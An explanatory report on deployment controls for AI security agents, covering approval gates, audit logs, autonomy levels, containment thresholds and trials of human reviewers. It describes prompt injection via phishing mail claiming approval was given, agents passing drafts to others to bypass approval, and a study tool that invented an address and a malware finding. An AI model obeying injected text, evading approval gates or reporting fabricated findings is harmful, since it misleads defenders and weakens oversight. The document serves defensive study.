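# Deployment controls for AI security tools: human verification, audit logs, version tracking, monitoring and red-teaming

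## What AI security tools do and how they go wrong

An AI security tool is a deployed system that uses a machine-learning model to detect, investigate or respond to attacks on computers, or to find and fix flaws in software. Organisations buy these tools mainly because their security staff receive far more warnings than they can read. Many of the tools close warnings as harmless, disconnect laptops, suspend accounts or write patches without human approval, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reviews it.

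### The path of an alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from alerts, which are automatic notices that an event, such as a burst of failed logins, matched a rule or looked unusual. Alerts come from network sensors, monitoring software on laptops and servers, and a central system that gathers logs and applies detection rules to them.

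*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Junior ("Tier 1") analysts triage new alerts, either escalating them to Tier 2 or dismissing them as harmless. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts. Tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders whom no alert has revealed, and work out afterwards what an intruder did.

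*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) describes a real attack handled by the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility at the University of Illinois, from the break-in to the forensic investigation. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into an NCSA server through a misconfigured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, then used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The network monitor raised about 1,100 alerts, including 1,069 for the same kind of login attempt. Nearly all the alerts concerned what the server did after the attacker had taken it over. Analysts cut the server off, opened a ticket and confirmed that a download was malicious. The forensic work continued into late December.

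Most alerts do not indicate a successful attack. Yang and colleagues examined 115 million alerts from a four-year period and classed 49% as "benign triggers", meaning that the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. At least another 27% were attacks that failed.

### Four kinds of tool

Detection classifiers work at the start of this path. They label a file, an email or a stretch of network traffic as malicious or benign. *Trident* (2026) presents a research classifier that uses language models and features of a program's behaviour to recognise malicious software.

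A triage agent takes over the Tier 1 analyst's job of investigating alerts and deciding which ones a person needs to see. Microsoft sells one, the Security Alert Triage Agent, as part of its Defender security suite. It began with emails that users report as suspicious, and a preview version also handles some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts. The agent marks and resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges an alert to be malicious. It writes an explanation for both verdicts, but an analyst has no reason to open the explanation for a false alarm because the agent has already resolved the alert.

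Containment agents intervene in the attack itself. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, also part of Defender, combines signals from devices, accounts and email into a single incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and then isolates the device or disables the account. Microsoft has published a timeline of a case at QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detection engines triggered at 09:23:20, the system selected isolation at 09:25:02, and the device was cut off by 09:25:28. The response took 128 seconds from the first detection, with no person involved, but the same timeline shows that a user had opened the malicious file earlier, between 08:30 and 09:22.

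The fourth kind of tool fixes flaws in software before anyone attacks it. CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind (2025), finds the flaws and writes the patches. In its first six months, its developers contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some of which had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Google made it available to customers as a managed service in July 2026. According to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026), it checks that a suspected flaw is real by building a working attack and running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment that the customer manages.

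### How widely organisations use them

Most SOCs now use some AI, but far fewer run an agent. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, surveyed 444 security staff for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026). In the survey, 79% said they use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The remaining 43% use them informally, and Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

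The figures on agent use come from companies that sell security products. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence vendor, in which 25% of security teams actively use agents, 20% are running a pilot, 35% are looking into adoption over the next one to two years and 20% have no plans. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports 39% in full production, from a survey by Dropzone AI, whose product investigates alerts. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, by Prophet Security, another vendor in that market, reports 40% deployed, 56% evaluating or piloting and 4% with no plans. The surveys asked different questions, and people who answer a survey from a seller of SOC agents have probably already thought about buying one, so the lower end of the range looks safer. A fair estimate for late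 2026 is that between a quarter and two-fifths of SOCs use agents.

Satisfaction with AI security tools lags behind their use. The Hacker News (2026) cites a benchmark of roughly 200 SOCs in which only about 10% reported excellent value from AI. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* summarises a second SANS survey, which asked 536 professionals about failures. Some 63% had seen significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Two-thirds had followed AI guidance in a wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% had done so more than twenty times. Respondents answered from memory, and nobody checked their answers against logs.

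### Missed attacks and wrongful containment

A missed attack, one of the two most harmful errors, is a real attack that the tool dismissed or never flagged. The intruder keeps working, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) lists data loss and system downtime among the results. A dismissal also leaves a record that a person or tool looked and found nothing. Missing logs can contribute to the error. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that an agent that never received a network log cannot determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server, and that a missing record is not evidence of safety. Some attacks raise no alert at all. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against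 their alert data.

The fair comparison for an AI triage agent is with what security teams manage without one. In the Dropzone survey, organisations never investigate 55% of alerts, and only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. Dropzone has an interest in the share of uninvestigated alerts being large. Even so, an agent that misses some attacks may catch more than an overloaded team that leaves half its alerts uninvestigated.

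Wrongful containment means blocking or disconnecting a legitimate user, device or service. The harm depends more on the target than on the evidence. Antipov notes that the same odd behaviour calls for different responses on an employee's laptop and on a payment server, where an automatic block can stop sales. Attackers can also trigger wrongful containment on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how someone could manipulate automated response into disrupting the business it protects.

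Microsoft states a confidence level of 99% or higher for its own containment actions, based on production data. That figure is precision, the share of actions taken against real attacks, and it implies up to one wrongful containment in every hundred actions. It doesn't measure missed attacks, since a system that acted only in the most blatant cases could score just as well. To limit the damage from wrongful containment, Microsoft makes device isolation expire after a time and lets staff reverse any action.

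A needless escalation takes only a few minutes of an analyst's day, but after thousands of them, analysts learn to ignore the tool and so miss attacks.

### Rare attacks and the example firm

Real attacks make up a tiny share of what a tool examines. At NCSA, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. When attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms, a result Ndichu and colleagues attribute to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy.

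An invented firm's SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day, a plausible load for a large company. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) gives the daily figure for enterprises as "upwards of 3,000", and Antipov cites an average of nearly 3,000 from a survey of 1,450 specialists by Vectra AI, which sells detection tools. Of the firm's alerts, 15 are real attacks and 2,985 are harmless. Counting one alert per attack is a simplification, since a single NCSA intruder generated 1,100 alerts. The firm's triage agent escalates 96% of real attacks and 10% of harmless alerts. Both rates are invented.

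| Alerts per day | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 14.4 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Harmless | 298.5 | 2,686.5 | 2,985 |
| Total | 312.9 | 2,687.1 | 3,000 |

The firm's analysts therefore receive about 313 alerts a day instead of 3,000. Of these, 14.4 are real, which is 4.6%, or roughly one in 22. The agent dismisses the other 2,687 or so, including 0.6 real attacks a day, or about four a week. An analyst would have to reopen about 4,500 dismissed alerts, on average, to find one missed attack.

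Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a script that dismissed every alert would be right 99.5% of the time, compared with the agent's 90%, but would miss all 15 attacks. The example also favors the agent, because its share of real attacks is fifty times NCSA's. At NCSA's rate, only about one in a thousand of the same agent's escalations would be a real attack.

### Inputs that attackers write, and tools that change

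Attackers write part of what the tool reads, including phishing emails, the commands an intruder types and the files a classifier examines. Because attackers can change these inputs, the rarity of attacks is harder to handle statistically than it would otherwise be. *Trident* cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection services such as VirusTotal and alter the code until nothing flags it. Tools that use language models are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads and may follow.

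Because of this contest, a classifier trained on last year's malicious software performs worse on this year's, which no longer resembles its training examples. The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier periodically on a selection of new samples labeled by experts, which means the tool itself also changes over time.

Tools change for other reasons too, and often the organisation that supplies the tool (the provider) makes the change, rather than the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Microsoft describes the upkeep of its containment models as continuous cycles of engineering and validation, with no "single static release point". Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* states that Google DeepMind continuously updates the software around CodeMender's models. Deployers also make changes. For example, an analyst who disagrees with the Microsoft triage agent about an email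 can save the correction as a lesson, which the agent then applies to similar messages. Because of such changes, a test result may no longer apply to the tool a few months later.

### Five controls

Five controls address these problems once a tool is in use. In human verification, a person approves the tool's actions before they happen or reviews its decisions afterwards. An audit log is a protected record from which someone can reconstruct a past decision or action. Version tracking records the exact version of the system that produced each decision. A version includes everything that determines the tool's behaviour: model, prompts, tools, permissions, reference data, thresholds and serving software. Continuous monitoring measures how the tool performs on live work, to detect missed attacks and drift. Drift is a change in performance over time caused by changes in the inputs, the attackers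 or the tool itself. A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to make the tool fail, using the methods a real attacker would use.

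## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

People can't approve everything an AI security tool does, so deployers must choose which actions need approval. The choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and how quickly someone could undo it.

### Before, during and after

With approval before an action, the tool prepares a step such as disabling an account, then waits at an approval gate until a named person allows it. With supervision, the tool acts at once while a person watches and can stop it or reverse what it did. With review afterwards, a person checks completed decisions, usually a sample, and corrects mistakes. Practitioners often call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop".

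Approval is the only one of these arrangements that can stop a wrongful containment before it starts, but it also delays every justified one. Supervision depends on a stop that works quickly, and many organisations don't know whether they have one. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled people on how fast they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Some 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% thought it would take longer. The poll covered AI systems in general, but for a containment agent even an hour is far too long, since Microsoft's agent cut off a device at QNET in 128 seconds.

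Nobody at the example firm could approve 2,687 dismissals a day, so people can realistically check them only afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, bases the form of oversight on how much freedom an agent has. Under its approach, people approve most or all decisions by the most restricted agents, approve only high-risk operations by the middle group, and review the actions of the freest agents afterwards.

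### The Security Autonomy Matrix

A single tool often needs more than one of these arrangements, because reading a mailbox carries a very different risk from emptying it. Lenny Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) provides a table for recording these choices, with one row for each security workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse. Zeltser sorts the agent's actions into five classes (Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete) and gives each class its own level of autonomy.

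| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person does all the work |
| L1 | Advisory | The AI recommends or drafts, and a person carries out the action |
| L2 | Supervised | The AI performs each action after a person approves it |
| L3 | Conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4 | Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards |

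In a shorter account for SANS, Zeltser calls the move from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, because L3 is the first level at which the AI acts without a person approving each action. The level names are not standard. In another Cloud Security Alliance scale, "Supervised" means a person approves a whole plan and the AI then carries out dozens of steps without asking again. In *Trust, Then Autonomy*, bfilar (2026) proposes another five-level scale and complains that vendors use "autonomous" for products that still need a person for every action. A buyer should ignore the label and ask exactly what the person approves.

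Each row records the autonomy levels, the accountable person, the gate, the remaining risk and its safeguard, and the events or date that reopen the decision. The example row below is for an agent that removes phishing mail. The approval queue, quarantine and two-message trigger come from Zeltser, while the job title and dates are invented.

| Decision | Entry for removing phishing mail from mailboxes |
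|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read at L4 (searches mailboxes for copies of a phishing message); Delete at L2 (removes them) |
| Accountable person | SOC manager |
| Gate | The email system holds each deletion until an analyst approves it |
| Residual risk and safeguard | An analyst could approve the removal of a legitimate message. Removed mail goes to a quarantine, and an administrator can restore it for 30 days |
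| Reevaluation trigger and expiration | Two legitimate messages removed in a quarter are grounds for less autonomy, and a new model version reopens the decision. The row expires after 12 months |

The removal counts as a Delete even though the quarantine keeps a copy. Zeltser's test is whether the AI can undo every change in the same system with the authority it already has, and a copy that someone saved in advance doesn't count. Otherwise a team could reclassify a dangerous action by adding a backup, and would discover the mistake only after the backup had lapsed. Cutting a laptop off the network is a Write because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious program is a Delete because it erases the contents of the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of what the intruder did.

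Zeltser says a recoverable quarantine can justify letting the agent handle routine removals alone, but also advises keeping an agent that reads untrusted content, including inbound email, at L2 or lower for any action whose mistakes are serious or hard to reverse, because of the risk of prompt injection. If a deployer needs the agent to have more autonomy, Zeltser recommends tighter limits on what it can reach or change. For phishing mail, the cautious approach is to start at L2 and move to L3 only for small batches that go to quarantine.

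The matrix combines older practices, such as minimal permissions and policy exceptions that expire, and did not come from an experiment. It is useful because it requires someone to write the decision down. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while another 39% used it informally with no policy.

### Enforcing the gate with permissions

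Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* states that "the prompt is not a perimeter." If a deployer's prompt told the phishing agent never to delete a message without approval, the instruction would usually work. It would fail in the cases the approval gate exists for, such as a phishing email with hidden text telling the agent that approval has already been given.

Permissions can enforce human approval even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. For example, a deployer can remove an agent's permission to delete mail and allow it only to submit deletion requests. The email system queues each request for an analyst, who approves or rejects it from a separate account, and carries out only the approved requests. A successful prompt injection can then add a bad request to the queue, but it can't delete mail without approval. The analyst may still approve the bad request, a separate weakness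 that researchers have tested in human reviewers.

Separate software can enforce finer limits than a simple permission can. In a tool that rfxn describes, the agent proposes how much approval an action needs, because it has the evidence, and a program called the Runner decides what that proposal allows. The Runner rejects any command that isn't on its fixed list, including any the agent invents. It also requires a person to confirm certain changes to scheduled tasks, however safe the agent rates them. This split makes sense, but if the agent under-rates a dangerous action, the action still goes through unless the Runner has a rule for it.

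Agents that work together can also bypass approval. If an agent that may only draft messages can pass its draft to one that may send them, the restriction on the first agent has no effect. Zeltser therefore wants deployers to block such hand-offs, and to give an agent a separate identity for each workflow so that the most permissive settings don't apply to all of them. Zeltser warns that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, the deployer should lower it to one that can be enforced.

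### When acting first pays

The matrix leaves open how sure a tool should be before it acts alone. A simple comparison of costs gives a first answer. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the harm avoided by acting now instead of after a person's review, and H the cost of containing something legitimate. Acting first avoids an expected harm of p × D and brings an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. It pays when

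p × D > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (D + H) > H, so the tool should act first when p exceeds H/(H + D).

Suppose D is $50,000. If isolating a laptop interrupts an afternoon's work, H might be $2,000, and the threshold is 2,000/52,000, or about 4%. If isolating a payment server stops sales, H might be $400,000, and the threshold is 400,000/450,000, or about 89%. If the probability is 60% for both machines, the tool should isolate the laptop and ask a person about the server.

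D is easy to overestimate because it covers only the damage done while the alert waits for review, not all the damage from a breach. D is smaller when reviewers respond quickly.

| Target | Threshold with D at $50,000 | Threshold with D at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop (H = $2,000) | 4% | 29% |
| Payment server (H = $400,000) | 89% | 99% |

A team that answers within minutes has less reason to let its tool act alone than a team that goes home at six.

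Commercial tools already sort actions by confidence. Abnormal AI's *How AI-Automated Threat Quarantine Actions Enable Smarter Response* describes using a score to quarantine high-confidence threats immediately, hold medium-confidence messages for an analyst, and deliver low-confidence ones with a warning. One set of cut-offs probably suits email, where most wrongly held messages do about the same harm, but it would suit containment badly because H varies so much between machines.

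### Wrong scores and provoked containment

The rule works only with a true probability, and a tool's confidence score may not be one. If a tool's scores are calibrated, about 90% of the alerts it scores at 90% are real attacks. Suppose a tool gives an alert on the payment server a score of 90%, just above the threshold. If the score is calibrated, acting avoids $45,000 of expected harm at an expected cost of $40,000. If only 70% of such alerts are real, acting avoids $35,000 at an expected cost of $120,000. The same overconfidence would not change the decision for the laptop, because 90% and 70% are both far above its 4% threshold.

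Calibration therefore matters most for the expensive targets, where it is also hardest to check because a firm sees few attacks on its payment servers. Microsoft's 99% precision figure is an average across all containment actions, and most of those could involve laptops. It would clear the 89% threshold only if it also holds for payment servers.

At the low end, the rule gives an answer that no firm would accept. About 4.6% of the example firm's escalated alerts are real. If all of them concerned laptops, that would be just above the 4% threshold, so under the rule the tool would isolate a laptop on every escalation. The firm would wrongly disconnect almost 300 laptops a day. The calculation still shows a small net benefit, with $720,000 of harm avoided against about $597,000 of disruption, but only because the rule holds H at $2,000 however many laptops are disconnected. In practice, the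 isolations would overwhelm the help desk by mid-morning, and H would rise with each further one.

A per-alert calculation doesn't show the total effect of mistakes that share a cause. For example, if a faulty detection update flags an ordinary program as malicious, the tool makes the same error on every machine that runs that program.

The rule fails more thoroughly when an attacker provokes containment on purpose, the kind of attack Enriquez examines. Someone who wants the payment server offline can generate convincing signs of an intrusion on it. The evidence pushes p towards 100%, which is correct in a sense, because an attacker really is at work. But containment now does the damage instead of preventing it, so D is close to zero or even negative. A better model would not necessarily help, but fixed exceptions do. In rfxn's design, every firewall block is checked against a list of addresses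 that the tool must never block, whatever the agent has concluded. A deployer should require approval for containing any target that an attacker would want disabled, even above the threshold.

### The dispute over speed

Some security leaders think human approval is already too slow. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer, speaking at the RSAC security conference in March 2026, called a human in the loop "just too slow when you have an agentic attack" and put the fastest breaches at thirty seconds. ReliaQuest, which sells automated response, says intruders take an average of 18 minutes to start moving from the first machine to others. In one ransomware case, it took 6 minutes.

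These figures support acting without approval less strongly than their sources suggest. A staffed SOC that approves an isolation within five minutes would be faster than the 18-minute average and slightly faster than the ransomware crew. In a thirty-second breach, even Microsoft's automatic response at QNET would have come too late to prevent the first damage. The case for acting without approval is much stronger at night and in small organisations, where realistically nobody would be available to respond.

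The argument became more urgent on 30 November 2026, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It warns about software such as ARTEX and Cairn, in which AI agents automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The frameworks use familiar techniques and exploit familiar weaknesses, but they work faster and attack more targets at once.

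Zorz (2026) notes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use the frameworks give up stealth for speed, and CISA tells defenders to look for high-volume bursts of activity. In the threshold rule, a fast and noisy intruder raises both D and p, and both changes favour acting before a person approves.

CISA asks organisations to designate authorised users who can perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. These users can act without first finding someone to approve the action, but CISA does not recommend autonomous containment. In separate guidance on adopting AI agents, CISA and its partners advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access.

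A second complaint is that approval becomes a formality. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, argues that people can't audit reasoning at machine speed and "merely serve as a rubber stamp". He blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The example firm's workload makes this plausible. It gets 313 escalations a day, or about one every four and a half minutes around the clock, and an analyst who had to approve an action for each would soon stop reading them. This is a reason to require approval for fewer actions rather than drop the requirement altogether. Tidwell's own plan still requires explicit approval of every recommendation from a newly introduced agent, and a supervisor's confirmation when an established agent attempts something unusual.

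A SecurityWeek contributor warns that a fully autonomous system feeds each of its outputs into its next decision, so one piece of bad data can corrupt everything after it. The contributor says that removing people creates "a single point of systemic failure". After the Black Hat conference in August 2026, ISG, a research and advisory firm, said that an AI may recommend a change without understanding which other systems depend on the one it changes. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that speakers at the same event called for human oversight of high-risk actions.

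The two sides mostly have different actions in mind. Isolating one laptop does little harm and is quick to undo, so waiting for approval gains little. Wiping a server or disabling every administrator's account can do more damage than the intruder, so a few minutes' delay is worth accepting. The two sides disagree mainly about actions that are both urgent and disruptive, such as cutting off a payment server during what looks like ransomware. No published measurement settles that disagreement, but practice is moving towards autonomy. The sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026) cites a survey in which 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

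### Expiring containment and other middle courses

Expiring containment keeps a person in charge of the outcome with very little loss of speed. The tool acts at once, and the restriction ends after a set time unless a person confirms it. The time limit lowers H. If a 15-minute limit reduced the cost of wrongly isolating the payment server from $400,000 to $50,000, the threshold would fall from 89% to 50%, and the tool could act alone on much weaker evidence.

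The weakness is that if nobody answers, the isolation ends and a real intruder gets back in. An intruder who knows the time limit can wait for it to expire. The better default depends on the target. An unconfirmed isolation of a payment server should lapse, because each extra hour of a mistaken isolation is so costly. A laptop's isolation should normally continue until someone lifts it, because the threshold for isolating a laptop is so low.

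In Zeltser's matrix, expiry applies to the agent's authority rather than to a particular containment. When a row passes its expiry date, every level above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's record. A laptop the agent has already disconnected stays disconnected, but the agent needs approval to disconnect another.

With pre-approved playbooks, managers agree before an incident, when there is less pressure, that certain steps may run under certain conditions, and staff test them in advance. Zeltser points to Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix, which lists only small, easily reversed actions and records who approved each one and how to undo it. Any action not on the list needs a person's approval.

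The preparation takes knowledge of the business. A security executive interviewed in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) described someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. A playbook would settle that question beforehand, if someone at the utility has time to write it.

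Limiting the number of actions an agent can take contains the errors that other controls miss. In Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers, an analyst approves each isolation at first. After three months of accurate isolations, the agent may act alone on high-confidence detections, up to five workstations per incident. The incident response lead must still approve isolating any server or any workstation beyond the fifth. At $2,000 a laptop, the agent acting alone can cost the firm at most $10,000 in one false incident.

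A limit per incident is not enough, since twenty false incidents would still take a hundred laptops offline. Nakrani, writing about AI agents in general, adds daily limits and a circuit breaker, which halts all actions of one kind when their rate suddenly rises. These limits are enforced outside the model, so an injected instruction can't raise them. But an intruder could use up the allowance by getting the tool to isolate five decoy machines before attacking a sixth, so the tool needs to alert someone as soon as it reaches a limit. Zeltser's sample row requires paging the on-call lead at every isolation.

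## How well human reviewers catch a triage agent's mistakes

Approval gates and expiring containment both depend on a person noticing when the tool is wrong. A reviewer can miss a real attack by closing an alert the agent escalated, or by agreeing with the agent that the attack is harmless. The evidence suggests that reviewers are fairly good at recognising attacks the agent has flagged, but much worse at recognising those it has cleared.

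### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research on two kinds of error that people make when they take automated advice. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an analyst disables an innocent employee's account because the agent recommended it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. For example, an analyst might check only the two suspicious logins in the agent's report and miss a third.

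The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes automation bias to people either overlooking signs that the machine is wrong or assuming its judgement is better than their own. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Experiments outside security have found that people follow wrong AI advice fairly rarely. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public did an identification task with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong on an easy item, about 8% of the cadets followed it, compared with 18% of the public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong one. The 560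 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher when it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

### Microsoft's randomised trial

The best measurement in security work comes from a trial of Microsoft's triage agent, which the company sells (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, without AI. The "Aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. The "Blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the "Aware" group, without knowing that an AI had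 chosen it.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the pool, so Bono created two for every queue by giving one malicious email a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email a "malicious" verdict, each with an explanation that fitted the email. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four times as many points for recognising a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one.

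| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Recognised the attack | 88% | 82% |
| False "malicious" | Wrongly called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Recognised a harmless email | 86% | 65% |
| False "not malicious" | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

In Bono's study, when the agent wrongly called an attack safe, analysts working with it (the Aware group) missed the attack 2.7 times as often as colleagues working without AI (the Blind group). Antipov reported in October 2026 that such analysts missed three times as many attacks, which matches Bono's result. Each analyst saw only one such email, and about 26 of the 56 Aware analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 Blind analysts. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the order of the emails may explain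 part of it. The Aware group saw the mislabelled attack in the part of the queue that the agent had ranked as harmless, and Bono doesn't report how often the Blind group missed it when it appeared in that part of the queue.

The analysts didn't defer in the same way to "malicious" verdicts. The differences between the groups in the first two rows of the table are not statistically significant, and the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp these verdicts, which seems right. However, both groups were poor at recognising the false alarms, and the Aware group cleared 12% of the attacks the agent had correctly flagged.

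Analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work if the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and they read only the rest. About 83% of that gain comes from the shorter queue, and only 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, rises by 77%.

Both figures assume an agent that makes no mistakes. Bono also calculated results for an agent with 80% precision that catches 80% of attacks, which is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. With that agent, analysts were still five times as productive. They caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore evidence that the agent saves a lot of time, but not that a realistic version catches more attacks.

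Bono argues that people shouldn't read the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. The trial's own numbers make this less obvious. Analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. If they read everything, the expected share of attacks caught with the 80% agent would be

0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.54 = 81%

instead of 70%. Eleven percentage points is a lot to give up, although reading every dismissal at the example firm would take 224 analyst-hours a day at five minutes each.

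Bono, the paper's only author, works for Microsoft, which used the results to sell the agent. Microsoft's launch announcement lists "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" but omits "per analyst minute", which turns a claim about time saved into one about detection. The 46% figure is awkward for Microsoft, which makes it more credible coming from the company.

### The South Florida field study

The trial covered one sitting of 25 emails. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study of a working SOC at a large university. Two doctoral students joined the SOC as junior analysts, and the team built an AI tool, the Companion, around the work they saw there. The Companion queries logs and outside reputation services, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't change anything in the SOC's systems.

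For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use the Companion on live alerts. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts. The analysts reused all or some of the draft text in 98 tickets (91%), but kept the verdict in only 72 (67%) and the recommendation in 74 (69%). In the other 34 tickets, they deleted the proposed action and recorded that none was needed, but usually kept the evidence that had led to it.

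| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts corrected 34 verdicts to be less serious and two to be more serious, and they accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Those 38 may all have been correct, but Bono's analysts also tended to agree when the agent cleared an email. If one of the 38 had been a real attack, this review would not have caught it.

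In the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, the analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty from the report. Fifteen of these tickets concerned the same alert, for traffic to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. Both attackers and students use these tunnels. The analysts knew that tunnels were common on this campus, but the Companion had no way to look that up. The analysts were probably right almost every time, and an agent that expresses uncertainty about every tunnel isn't much help. But anyone who later investigates a break-in through one of those tunnels will find a report marked "benign" with no mention of uncertainty.

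In the first four weeks, the analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion. It gave the results of its lookups as text, and although the text was accurate, they weren't willing to rely on it. One insisted on repeating the queries by hand. On 28 May 2026 the researchers added separate software that opened the same web page as the Companion at each lookup and put a screenshot of it in the report. Over the final four weeks of the study, analysts used the Companion for 48% of the SOC's tickets.

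Screenshots made checking easier because the Companion's language model, which could only produce text, couldn't fake them. A model can describe a lookup that never happened, and a reader can't tell that description from a true one without running the query again. The analysts were also used to screenshots because they attached them to their own reports. Use may also have risen because the analysts were getting to know the tool, or because the researchers revised its report layout in July.

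A genuine screenshot can support a wrong conclusion. In one ticket, a Windows computer had contacted a legitimate service that tells users their internet address. Some data-stealing malware uses such services, so the alert linked to a sample of that malware as background reading. The Companion looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the computer, and a screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. In another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

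The study can't show how often the Companion or the analysts were right. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and the analysts had read the Companion's reasoning before they decided, so their agreement with it isn't separate evidence. The analysts also chose which tickets to give it, and three of them handled 100 of the 108. Banstola and colleagues, who built the tool, suggest that their observations ease the worry about analysts trusting AI too much, but the data can't support that conclusion. Experienced staff used the Companion unofficially and at their own risk, which gave them good reason to be careful, yet one analyst said "I don't work tickets without the Companion" near the end.

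### Correcting a written summary

Reviewers also check what an AI writes about an incident after the investigation ends. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, asked 18 Google security analysts to work with summaries of 50 past incidents. In 61% of 211 comparisons, analysts preferred the original human summary to one written entirely by AI. They found the AI had left out important details in 35% of cases and got facts wrong in 42%. One AI summary implied malware had been blocked before it could run, although its first stage had run.

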